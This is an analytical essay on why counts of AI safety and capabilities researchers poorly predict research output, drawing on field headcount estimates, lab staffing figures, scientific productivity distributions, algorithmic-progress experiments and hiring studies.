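# Why research input counts poorly predict safety or capabilities output

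## What gets counted, and what the counts say

AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect and limit harm when they do not. AI capabilities research aims to make AI systems more capable, or to make a given capability cheaper. Both go on at the same time, often inside the same companies. People who worry about AI often ask how the two efforts compare, because they fear that developers will learn to build powerful systems faster than anyone learns to control them. Donors deciding where to give, officials drafting rules and graduates choosing a career could all use the answer.

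Ideally, people would compare research output, meaning how much the research changes what AI systems can do or how safely they do it. Papers and code are not output in this sense, because a paper can be published and change nothing. But there is no agreed measure of safety output, and some safety successes are accidents that never happen. So people compare research input instead, meaning the time, money, computing power and, increasingly, labor of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that go into the work. People are the easiest input to count from outside. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which is one person's full working time for a year. Two researchers who each spend half their working time on safety for a year make one FTE.

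### From headcount to output

Simple arithmetic connects the headcount to the output. In either field, total output is the number of researchers multiplied by the average output per researcher. Dividing the safety version of that equation by the capabilities version gives:

output ratio = headcount ratio × ratio of average output per person

This is an identity, so it holds whatever the facts are. Output per unit of input is called research productivity, so the last term can be called the "productivity ratio". Suppose a perfect census found one safety researcher for every twenty capabilities researchers. If the average researcher achieves equally much in both fields, safety output is a twentieth of capabilities output. If the average safety researcher achieves four times as much, it is a fifth, and if a quarter as much, an eightieth. The census is the same in all three cases, so relative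 output can't be calculated from it without also knowing the productivity ratio.

Safety output and capabilities output also have no common unit, so anyone who divides one by the other must first decide how much safety is worth how much capability. How much this matters depends on what the count is for.

Some people want only a level: how many safety researchers are there? Turning that into a statement about progress takes an assumption about output per person, though in safety alone. Others want a ratio, safety staff against capabilities staff, and for them the whole identity applies, units included. A trend needs less. If the productivity ratio stays constant from year to year, the output ratio rises and falls in step with the headcount ratio, and nobody has to know the productivity ratio itself or find a common unit. In growth rates, approximately:

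growth of output ratio = growth of safety headcount − growth of capabilities headcount + growth of productivity ratio

Constancy is still a strong assumption, but it is a good deal weaker than knowing the value.

### About 600 people, or several thousand

The most detailed public count is a spreadsheet of organizations. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 FTEs work on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from his 2022 figures of 300 and 100. For each organization, he checked the team page, LinkedIn and publications, then made what he called "an intuitive guess". The technical list has 70 organizations, 67 of them still active. The largest is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50 FTEs, followed by Anthropic with 40. More than half the entries have five people or fewer.

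Only about 160 of the roughly 490 FTEs in the non-technical table are labelled "research". The largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, at 50, and the table also includes campaigning groups such as Pause AI, at 20. The relevant figure for a comparison with capabilities research is therefore the 600, perhaps with a modest addition.

Readers of the analysis disagreed about what the size of the safety field meant. One compared it with the workforce dealing with climate change to show how tiny the field is. Another objected that most "green jobs" are not research jobs. A further reply listed precedents ranging from about 400,000 FTEs for the Apollo program to one, Newton, for the law of gravitation (ChatGPT supplied the figures, with web search), and suggested that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Both the alarm and the reassurance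 depend on a guess about output per person, and precedents that vary this widely do little to narrow it.

The total is also open to doubt. McAleese included teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and conceded that many more staff might work on safety some of the time. The reference page *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much higher estimate from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which puts "several thousand people" on major AI risks when researchers at the big labs and in universities are included. That estimate may cover a wider category of work as well as reflect a more thorough search, so the two figures can't be treated as lower and upper bounds on the same quantity.

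### One company, two counts

The best-known recent estimate of the share of AI company staff who work on safety comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, March 2026), which calls it "a rough estimate". According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary by the news-curation site Mentat, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Mentat adds that the counting method is undisclosed and the term "safety role" is undefined, so the figures deserve some caution.

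They deserve more once they stand next to the spreadsheet, which covers three of the same four companies.

| Company | McAleese, technical safety FTEs, 2025 | Olson, safety staff, March 2026, as reported by Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind together | 70 | about 170 (the remainder) |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 |
| Total | 85 | about 373 |

The two counts differ by a factor of thirteen for OpenAI and about two and a half for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Timing explains almost none of this, since a team of 15 growing at the field's average rate would have reached only 18 in a year. Adding the 10 people whom McAleese lists at OpenAI under governance to the original 15 still leaves a factor of eight. Because the discrepancy varies so much between companies, no single correction would turn one count into the other. Ranking the three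 companies by safety staff would put OpenAI last using the spreadsheet and probably first using the column's figures.

Most of the gap probably comes from how each author defined safety work. Mentat points out that alignment research, red-teaming, trust-and-safety and policy are different jobs. Alignment researchers try to give a model the right aims, red-teamers attack a model to find its faults, and trust-and-safety staff deal with users who abuse a product. A large consumer company needs many trust-and-safety staff, so a count that includes them will be far higher than a count of people who publish safety research.

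Part-time work also makes the counts diverge. If 500 engineers at a company each spend a tenth of their time on safety, they supply 50 FTEs, but an outsider reading team pages would find none of them. McAleese cited this as a weakness of the method when a reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team alone had passed 40, compared with 30 in the table.

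Dual-use work is harder to count because even perfect timesheets would not show whether it belongs under safety or capabilities. In training on human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model toward the answers people prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce something harmful, but also far more useful and easier to sell. The definitions at the start of this section classify work by its purpose, and an engineer can intend both results at once. Any rule for dividing that engineer's time between safety and capabilities is a convention, and the choice of rule changes the ratio of safety to capabilities work.

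### Salespeople in the denominator

The 11,000 employees in the reported ratio are total staff, and many of them do no research. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the companies' open positions. Sales and related roles made up 31% of open jobs at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% and 7%. Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs, and that one listing may produce ten hires or none, so the percentages cannot be applied to existing staff. Still, the percentages make it unlikely that total staff is a good proxy for the number of capabilities researchers.

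Counting only research staff can change the ratio considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of the 11,000 did research and that all 373 safety staff were among them. Safety would then be about 14% of research staff, compared with 3.4% of all staff. If many of the 373 worked in trust-and-safety or policy instead, the 14% would drop. The 3.4% is a reasonable description of how a company spends its payroll but a poor description of how it divides its research.

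The four companies' totals also don't cover the same kinds of work. Denain and Hutcheson note that Google's existing sales organization handles distribution for Google DeepMind's Gemini models, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring their own salespeople. xAI had 27 openings for producing and labeling training data, work that other labs tend to outsource or keep out of public view. A company can therefore raise its apparent safety share by outsourcing its labelers, without changing its research.

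Total headcount also changes quickly. Fortune (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with the new hires largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. If safety staff stayed at 200, that growth would cut the safety share from 4.4% to 2.5%. How much of that fall reflected a shift in research would depend on how many of the 3,500 new hires were researchers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* counts the labs' publications instead, which excludes sales staff but introduces other distortions.

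### Is the field growing, and how fast?

Growth rates can be more reliable than the counts behind them, because if an estimate misses the same fraction of people every year, the growth rate is unaffected. McAleese fitted an exponential curve to the technical data and found growth of 21% a year in FTEs and 24% in organizations. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, with growth of roughly 30% a year.

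One reader compared the 21% growth in safety headcount with other data on capabilities researchers, which suggested growth of 30 to 40% a year. If both figures are right, the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is shrinking by 7 to 14% a year, and output per person in safety would have to grow 7 to 16% a year faster than in capabilities to keep the output ratio constant. Company headcounts have at times grown much faster, though they include all staff, not only capabilities researchers. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 staff within one year, apparently 2023, and OpenAI from 375 to 770.

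The 21% growth rate also has a weakness. McAleese had only present-day sizes, so the model gives each organization its current size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year it began. Based on the table's founding dates, the whole technical field nearly doubles from 56 FTEs in 2015 to 108 in 2016, because OpenAI and four academic or nonprofit groups enter the data at their 2025 sizes. A reader who had been in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. The curve tracks the founding of organizations, weighted by their current size, and omits growth within them. Since surviving groups mostly get bigger, the true growth rate is probably above 21%.

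Another reader noticed that the 2022 version listed fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 version listed more than 100 for the same year. The revisions to past years all went upward. This would be expected if each new search found people who had worked on safety for years without being listed, in which case the current list must be missing people too. The reader estimated the current undercount at 50 to 100%, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people.

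McAleese gave two reasons for the revisions: the new list had more organizations, and the model of their growth had changed. The old model started every organization at one person and grew it steadily to its current size, while the new one uses the current size throughout. The discovery of more organizations supports the objection, but the change of model weakens it, because it raises the estimates for past years without implying that anyone is missing today. How much of the revision came from each is unknown, so 50 to 100% looks like an upper range for the undercount due to late discovery. That range excludes part-time staff and any undercount of staff at organizations already in the table. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, told McAleese that the center had about 18 technical FTEs, against 10 in the table.

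Counts can also err in the other direction. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), the earlier count, listed 5 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a deliberately conservative figure for an institute with 21 research fellows, many of whom also worked elsewhere. The 2025 table lists 25. A member of the centre then commented that perhaps a quarter of those 25 worked on the relevant questions, which would bring the number back to about 6. The main change was in the counting rule, but someone comparing the two published figures would have seen a fivefold expansion. The same comparison across the whole non-technical field, from 100 to 500 in three years, implies growth of 71% a year, more than twice the rate on the fitted line.

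### What better counting would fix

These are all errors in the headcount, and most of them can be fixed. The companies know who works on which team. If they published research FTEs under a shared definition that included part-time work and excluded sales staff, the factor of thirteen at OpenAI would disappear, and only dual-use work would still need a convention for how to count it.

An exact headcount would still leave the productivity ratio unknown. A payroll doesn't show whether one of the 15 or the 200 at OpenAI accounts for half of what the team achieves, whether the team has enough computing power to run its experiments, or how much of the year's work duplicated something another lab had already tried. Doubling McAleese's 600 to satisfy the critics would double the headcount ratio, but it would double the output ratio only if the people added achieve as much on average as those already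 counted.

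## How unequal research output is, between people and between ideas

Individual researchers differ enormously in how much they achieve, and the more they differ, the less reliably a headcount predicts output. Most of the evidence comes from science at large, where people have been counting papers and citations for decades. Papers and citations aren't research output in the strict sense, but they give some idea of how unequal researchers are.

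### Papers per person

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* for 1907–1916 and the contributions of physicists listed in a historical reference work. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) summarizes his finding that the number of people with n papers was about 1/n² of the number with one. For every 100 people who wrote a single paper, about 25 wrote two, 11 wrote three and one wrote ten. The fractions 1/n² add up to 1.645, so about 61% of authors should have a single paper, and Lotka found about 60%. The exponent varies between data sets but is often close to 2 (Black, 2004, *Lotka's law*).

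William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, proposed an explanation for this kind of inequality in 1957 after studying publication records at large research laboratories. To publish a paper, he argued, a scientist has to find a good problem, work on it, recognize a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write it up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper and make the changes referees ask for. If output is proportional to the product of these abilities, small advantages compound. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

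The product of many independent factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, because its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend toward a bell curve. The standard deviation of the natural logarithm of output, s, measures how unequal output is. At s = 1, a person one standard deviation above the median on this log scale produces 2.7 times as much as the median person, and at s = 1.5, 4.5 times as much.

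*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012), a management study, was the largest test of the older assumption that performance itself follows a bell curve. It covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes in 198 samples. The 490,185 researchers came from 54 fields, and each had published in one of their field's top five journals between January 2000 and June 2009. In every field, a power law fitted the number of papers per person better than a bell curve did. In a power law, the share of people above a high level x is proportional to x^−α, so doubling x always divides that share by the same factor. In agriculture, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more papers, but 460 did.

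O'Boyle and Aguinis's comparison is good evidence against the bell curve but weak evidence for the power law, because they tested only those two curves. A lognormal distribution also produces far more extreme cases than a bell curve does.

### The share of the top tenth

For a lognormal, the share of output that comes from the best researchers depends only on s. The top fraction p consists of everyone whose log output lies more than z standard deviations above the middle, where z is 1.28 for the top 10% and 2.33 for the top 1%. To turn a share of people into a share of output, weight each person by what they produce. For a bell curve of logarithms, this weighting leaves the shape unchanged and moves the center up by s standard deviations, because the bell-curve density at u, multiplied by e^(su), is proportional to the density at u − s. The cutoff now lies z − s above the center instead of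 z, which gives:

share of output from the top p = Φ(s − z)

Here Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a pure power law, with α greater than 1, the corresponding share is p^(1 − 1/α).

A study of Polish science provides a check on both formulas. In *Top Research Performance Over Time*, Kwiek and Roszka (2024) ranked 152,043 scientists within their disciplines by their publications in five six-year periods from 1992 to 2021. The table compares their results with three lognormals and a power law whose α is chosen so that the top 10% produce half of the output.

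| | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 3% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, s = 1 | 39% | 26% | 19% | 9% |
| Lognormal, s = 1.28 | 50% | 36% | 27% | 15% |
| Lognormal, s = 1.5 | 59% | 44% | 35% | 20% |
| Power law, α = 1.43 | 50% | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| Polish scientists (Kwiek and Roszka) | almost 50% | about 30% | about 20% | about 10% |

The Polish figures lie between the rows for the lognormals with s = 1 and s = 1.28. The power law gives the top 1% two and a half times their actual share. The Polish shares barely changed in thirty years, while the number of publishing scientists per period grew fourfold, from about 23,000 to 93,000. A field can apparently grow a great deal without its output becoming more or less concentrated.

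### Power law or lognormal?

Researchers still dispute which of the two curves fits better, partly because the curves look alike over most of their range. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* calls the distinction "notoriously difficult", says many papers get it wrong, and judges that lognormals usually fit better. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley's *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* considers more than these two curves. It separates pure power laws, lognormals, distributions with exponential tails and roughly symmetric ones, links each to a different underlying process, and proposes a method for testing them against each other.

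How unequal research output looks depends at least as much on how output is measured as on the shape of its distribution. Nobody can write a thousand good papers a year, but there is no such limit on how widely people use an idea. *How much does performance differ between people?*, Daniel and Todd's review of many occupations, found that the top 1% account for anything from 4% to more than 80% of total output, with startup valuations near the upper end. Assuming a bell curve, the figure for jobs such as cook or mail carrier is 3 to 3.7%.

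Readers of that review objected that such figures exaggerate differences in ability. Scientists tend to cite the paper that everyone else cites, even when the next best is nearly as good. One reader asked whether a funder should pay a thousand times as much for a researcher with a thousand times the citations, when a slightly weaker researcher might have done work almost as useful. This is a strong objection to citation counts. Paper counts understate differences, because they treat a trivial paper and a great one as equal. A range for s of 1 to 1.5 seems reasonable for research output, but this is a judgment, and nobody has measured s directly for AI safety or capabilities output.

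### Skill, luck and staying on top

Luck alone can produce very unequal results, as in a lottery where every ticket has the same chance. If research worked this way, a headcount would still be a fair measure of a field's prospects. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues tried to separate luck from lasting differences between people. They reconstructed thousands of scientific careers and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years.

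Sinatra and colleagues found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of that person's papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prizewinning work late in his career, after Yale had made him retire. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first twenty years, but only because they publish more papers then. When the researchers shuffled the papers within each career, the timing of the most-cited paper looked the same.

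Luck alone could not explain the differences between people, however, because the scientists who wrote the most-cited papers tended to have other well-cited papers too. Sinatra and colleagues modeled a paper's impact as Q × p, where p is the luck of the project and Q is a personal factor that stays constant through a career. They estimated the variance of the natural logarithm as 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for Q and 0.33 for the number of papers a person writes. A scientist one standard deviation above the median in Q gets about 1.6 times the median impact from any given project, while a project one standard deviation above the median in luck gets 2.6 times.

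For a single paper, luck accounts for about four-fifths of the variance in log impact, and s is about 1.07. Over a career, good and bad luck largely cancel. With 28 papers, the typical number in the model, luck adds about 0.06 to the variance of a career's log total. Q and the number of papers together add 0.72, which includes a small term because people with a high Q also publish slightly more, so s is about 0.9 for a whole career. The main analysis covered people with at least twenty years of publications, so the spread among everyone who starts a research career is probably wider.

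Productivity rankings are also fairly stable. *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes* (Kwiek and Szymula) followed about 324,000 scientists in 38 countries and sorted them by publication rate into a top fifth, a middle three-fifths and a bottom fifth at each of three career stages. About 60% of those in the top fifth were still there at the next stage, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Only 1.1 to 2.8% of those in the top or bottom fifth moved to the opposite fifth. The sample includes only people still publishing after at least 25 years, so it leaves out people who started badly and quit.

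Smaller studies that Kwiek and Szymula summarize also find that many top researchers stay on top, though with a good deal of turnover. Among 497 French physicists, 66% of the top quarter remained in it over 1986–1997. Among 2,883 top Italian scientists, 35% kept their rank through three consecutive four-year periods. Early success brings money, students and collaborators, which make the next success easier, so these findings don't show that talent alone keeps people on top.

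### Large fields and small teams

Much of this inequality averages out over many people. If output is lognormal, the standard deviation of one person's output is √(e^(s²) − 1) times the average, which is 1.3 times at s = 1 and 2.9 times at s = 1.5. For the total output of n people drawn independently from the same population, this ratio is smaller by a factor of √n.

| Researchers | Standard deviation of total output, s = 1 | Standard deviation of total output, s = 1.5 |
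|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 130% |
| 30 | 24% | 53% |
| 600 | 5% | 12% |
| 12,000 | 1% | 3% |

At 600 people, roughly the number of technical safety researchers in McAleese's count, the error is about 12% even with the more unequal distribution. A capabilities field twenty times as large would add almost nothing to the error in the ratio. The headcount itself is much more uncertain, since one reader put the undercount of safety researchers at 50 to 100%.

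For a team of 30, the error is 53%, and the difference between two such teams has a standard deviation of about 75% of the average team's output. The errors are also skewed, because at s = 1.5, 77% of researchers achieve less than the average. Most small teams therefore fall somewhat short of what their size suggests, and a few do far better. More than half the organizations on McAleese's technical list have five people or fewer, and at that size headcount is nearly useless for predicting what an organization will achieve. Selective hiring doesn't necessarily reduce the errors, because, as 80,000 Hours notes, differences are often larger among top performers than among scientists in general.

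If a lab happens to employ two exceptional people this year, it will probably still have an advantage next year if they stay. Averaging over several years therefore removes less of the error in comparisons between labs than it would if each year were independent. This persistence helps when comparing a lab with its own past, because much of the error is the same in both years and cancels.

All of this assumes that both fields draw researchers from the same population. If one attracts better researchers, its average output per researcher will be higher regardless of the field's size.

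### If the tail is heavier

Under a power law, the smoothing can fail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the average is also infinite if α is 1 or less. Lotka's rule, taken literally, puts α at 1. If the number of people with exactly n papers falls as 1/n², the number with at least n falls roughly as 1/n, so the average keeps rising as the sample grows. Working hours limit how many papers a person can actually write, but the influence of a discovery has no obvious limit.

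With α = 1.5, the top 1% produce about 22% of output, close to the 20% for a lognormal with s = 1.5. The average is finite but the variance is infinite, so there is no finite standard deviation. The typical error, as a share of the total, still shrinks as a field grows, but in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of people instead of the square root. Going from 30 people to 600 shrinks it by a factor of about 2.7, compared with 4.5 for the lognormal.

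The two distributions differ most in rare events. Under this power law, there is about a 1 in 130 chance that at least one of 600 researchers achieves as much as the whole field is expected to achieve. Under the lognormal, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. The two fields would look much alike in most periods. But anyone who thinks AI safety may depend on a single discovery on the scale of Newton's is in effect assuming the heavier tail, and under that assumption even a perfect count of the researchers in a large field would do little to help predict whether the discovery will come.

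With either curve, the calculation treats 600 people as 600 separate draws, but researchers who pursue the same idea often succeed or fail together. If the 600 were split evenly among 20 lines of work, and all the inequality were between those lines, with s = 1.5, the standard deviation of the field's output would be 65% rather than 12%. So how much a large headcount evens out luck depends on how many independent ideas people are working on and how unequal those ideas are.

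### A few ideas, most of the gains

Experiments provide evidence on how unequal ideas are in capabilities research. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer in 2023 could match a 2012 model's performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which innovations produced that gain.

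The researchers began with ablation experiments, swapping out one component of a working system and measuring how much worse it got. The system was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Most changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the rule that determines how strongly each unit responds, improved efficiency by 17%, and a newer way of encoding word order improved it by 44%. The choice among three common schedules for adjusting the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%. The largest gain, 87%, came from moving the step that rescales signals inside the network.

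The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the complete modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older network design that reads text one piece at a time, and found a 7.9-fold improvement. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for switching from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold improvement. Combining the gains credited to individual ideas can therefore overstate what the ideas achieved together.

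That left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained, so they trained LSTMs, 2017-style Transformers and modern Transformers at a range of sizes. As computation increased, the two kinds of Transformer improved at almost the same rate, but the LSTMs improved more slowly. The modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. The advantage was about 77-fold when extrapolated to the amounts of computation typical of 2017.

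The value of the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule also depends on scale. Developers who follow it train on more data instead of putting most of their extra computation into larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from published formulas. Extrapolating everything to the computation used in 2023 gave the following breakdown.

| Innovation | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
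|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold figure. Better data, better tokenization and many small innovations might explain the gap.

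The totals are much less certain than the ranking. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, far below the scale of models in 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in improvement rates between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a cruder version of the same adjustment gave an even wider range. In every version, the two leading innovations accounted for most of the progress. But better tuning might have improved the LSTMs, and the study included no experiments on training data. It also stops at 2023, before the rise of models that reason at length before answering. On the other hand, it tested only innovations that researchers had already adopted, and including failed ideas would make the distribution even more unequal.

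Eight people wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer. They built on other people's work, and many more people later made large models practical, so it would be wrong to credit the eight with 72% of a decade's progress. Still, a census of AI researchers in 2017 would not have shown that one small group's project mattered so much more than the rest. Early tests might not have shown it clearly either, because an idea whose value grows with scale can look modest in a small experiment.

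Dependence on scale also weakens the link between research and its results over time. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of Transformers with the same design, trained on ever more computation. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twofold when measured against a simpler Transformer. This growth comes entirely from spending more on computation, with no new ideas or additional researchers. Dividing it by the number of researchers would wrongly suggest that they were becoming more productive.

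These experiments measure how much computation a model needs to predict text to a given standard, which shows nothing about safety ideas, and safety research has no comparable common scale. Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to judge its answers against written principles, appears in the paper only as an example of work that makes models more useful without reducing the computation needed for this stage of training. Researchers could run a similar experiment on a single behavior, for example by removing one safety training method at a time and measuring how much more often the model helps with dangerous requests. That would show how unequal the methods are for that behavior, but not how to weigh that behavior against others or against research that helps people detect a dangerous model. On this evidence, the belief that a few ideas also dominate safety progress rests on an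 analogy with capabilities research. The analogy is plausible, and if it holds, the 12% error for a field of 600 is too low.

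## Senior researchers and where they work

Safety and capabilities researchers may come from different populations, because people choose their field and employers choose among the people who apply. The lognormal curve gives an idea of how far apart their average output could be. With s = 1, the top tenth of researchers produce 39% of the output, so a field that hired only from that tenth would have 3.9 times the population's average output per person. No employer can choose that well. Suppose instead that employers rank candidates by some signal, such as publications or interviews, and hire the top fraction p. If the signal's correlation with log output is r, selection works only on the part of the variation that the signal captures, so rs takes the place of s in the earlier formula:

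average output of those hired ÷ population average = Φ(rs − z) / p

With r = 0.5 and s = 1, hiring the top tenth raises average output to 2.2 times the population average. If one field hired this way and the other hired at random, an estimate of their relative output from exact headcounts would still be off by that factor.

### Pay, publishing and mission

Universities do some of the safety research, and they can't match company pay. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publications to US Census employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. By 2021, those at the 99th percentile of pay earned $1.94 million a year in industry and $392,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

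The people who leave universities may also be unusually good. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future*, report that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. The figure comes from a model by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, based on nearly seven million papers. The two groups differ in career stage as well as citations, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of citations. It also doesn't show that most highly cited researchers have left universities. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that about 3.4% of AI academics moved to industry each year in the early 2020s.

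In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of publications. They followed about 18,000 people who first submitted papers to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar referee ratings and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Since the papers were of similar quality, the extra moves were probably due more to luck with referees than to better research. Companies do select on publications, but these are a noisy signal. Preferences also matter, since acceptance raised female students' chances of getting a tenure-track job but not a job at a top firm.

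These studies track moves from universities to companies, which isn't the same as moving from safety to capabilities. The companies also employ safety researchers and pay them company salaries. When a strong academic safety researcher joins Anthropic's safety team, the average quality of safety researchers doesn't change.

Employers can also compete for researchers by letting them publish. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that researchers accept salaries roughly 20% lower for industry jobs that allow publication than for comparable jobs that forbid it. A safety team often has less to lose by publishing than a team with a valuable new training method, so it may be able to hire equally good people for less money.

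A company's mission can also attract people, though not always to safety research. In *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, Nolan (2025) reports data from the venture capital firm SignalFire showing that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost eleven to one. Nolan attributes Anthropic's appeal partly to its commitment to safety, the autonomy it gives staff, and the popularity of its models with developers. Anthropic was also growing fast, which would tilt the ratios anyway. The figures cover engineers in general, many of whom presumably went on to build models and products, so a reputation for safety can improve a company's capabilities research too.

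Some safety work is possible only inside a frontier company. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a fellowship program for new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees distinguished research on new safety methods from work on building those methods into commercial models. The second kind of work involves reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders can't study it. Companies fill these jobs largely from their existing engineers, so in this area safety and capabilities staff come from much the same population.

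None of these sources directly compares safety researchers with capabilities researchers, so it isn't clear which field has better researchers on average. Pay probably favors capabilities, at least outside the companies, and freedom to publish probably favors safety. The balance may also be shifting, since the gap between top pay in industry and at universities grew fivefold between 2001 and 2021. That could distort comparisons of trends too.

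### Choosing what others work on

A headcount counts a senior researcher as one person, although senior researchers often decide what many others work on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quantified part of the skill behind those decisions in its model of how AI research might speed up. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) calls this part "research taste", meaning skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model multiplies taste by the rate at which a company completes experiments, so doubling either has the same effect.

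In the model, taste follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and someone at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has 3.7. The logarithm of taste therefore has a standard deviation of ln(3.7)/3.1, or about 0.42, far below the range of 1 to 1.5 for research output. These figures are compatible because output is the product of taste and other factors. The 0.42 is also close to the 0.46 for Q, the personal factor in Sinatra and colleagues' model of citations.

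The direct evidence is thin. The modelers cite a survey of 12 people, which they say deserves little weight. The answers suggested that taste rises by about the same factor per standard deviation near the top as across the whole upper half of the distribution. In April 2026, the group moved its forecasts to earlier dates, but none of the four reasons Kokotajlo (2026) lists in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* concerns human research taste.

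The model treats a company's research taste as the average of its researchers' taste. On that assumption, the top 0.3% of researchers supply only about 1% of the total. If a company with 1,000 researchers lost its best three, its average taste would fall by 0.7%.

One reader objected that the top 0.3% probably add more than this, because they can set directions for other people. One of the modelers replied that the team had planned to replace the average with something else but had run out of time. The modeler thought a more faithful version would be complicated, because it would have to track how much computing power each person or AI could use for experiments.

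The objection seems right, and the reply largely grants it. To see how much is at stake, suppose that a lead with a taste of 3.7 works with researchers of median taste and chooses a fraction w of the team's experiments:

team taste = 1 + 2.7w

Averaging amounts to assuming that everyone chooses the same number of experiments. In a team of 20, the lead's share of the choices, w, is then 1/20, and the lead makes the team's taste about 14% higher than with a median researcher as lead. If the lead chooses half of the experiments, the gain is 135%. A lead with a taste of 0.5 who chooses every experiment halves what the team achieves, however good the others are.

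### Training junior researchers

Senior researchers also train junior ones, and the safety field seems short of people who can do it. MATS's interviewees said each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality suffers. Organizations with money to hire therefore turn promising people away and look for those who need almost no supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* similarly found that hiring managers struggled most to find people who could own and lead work independently. In June, *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organizations. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6% were open to people early in their careers.

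*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) is more encouraging. The 38 leaders surveyed had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. Barnes concluded that people don't need ten years of experience to contribute. Respondents said that one to three years of relevant experience plus a short course could be enough, but they excluded technical research jobs, which matter most for a comparison with capabilities research. On balance, the shortage of research leads looks real, though the evidence consists of interviews and one small count of job advertisements.

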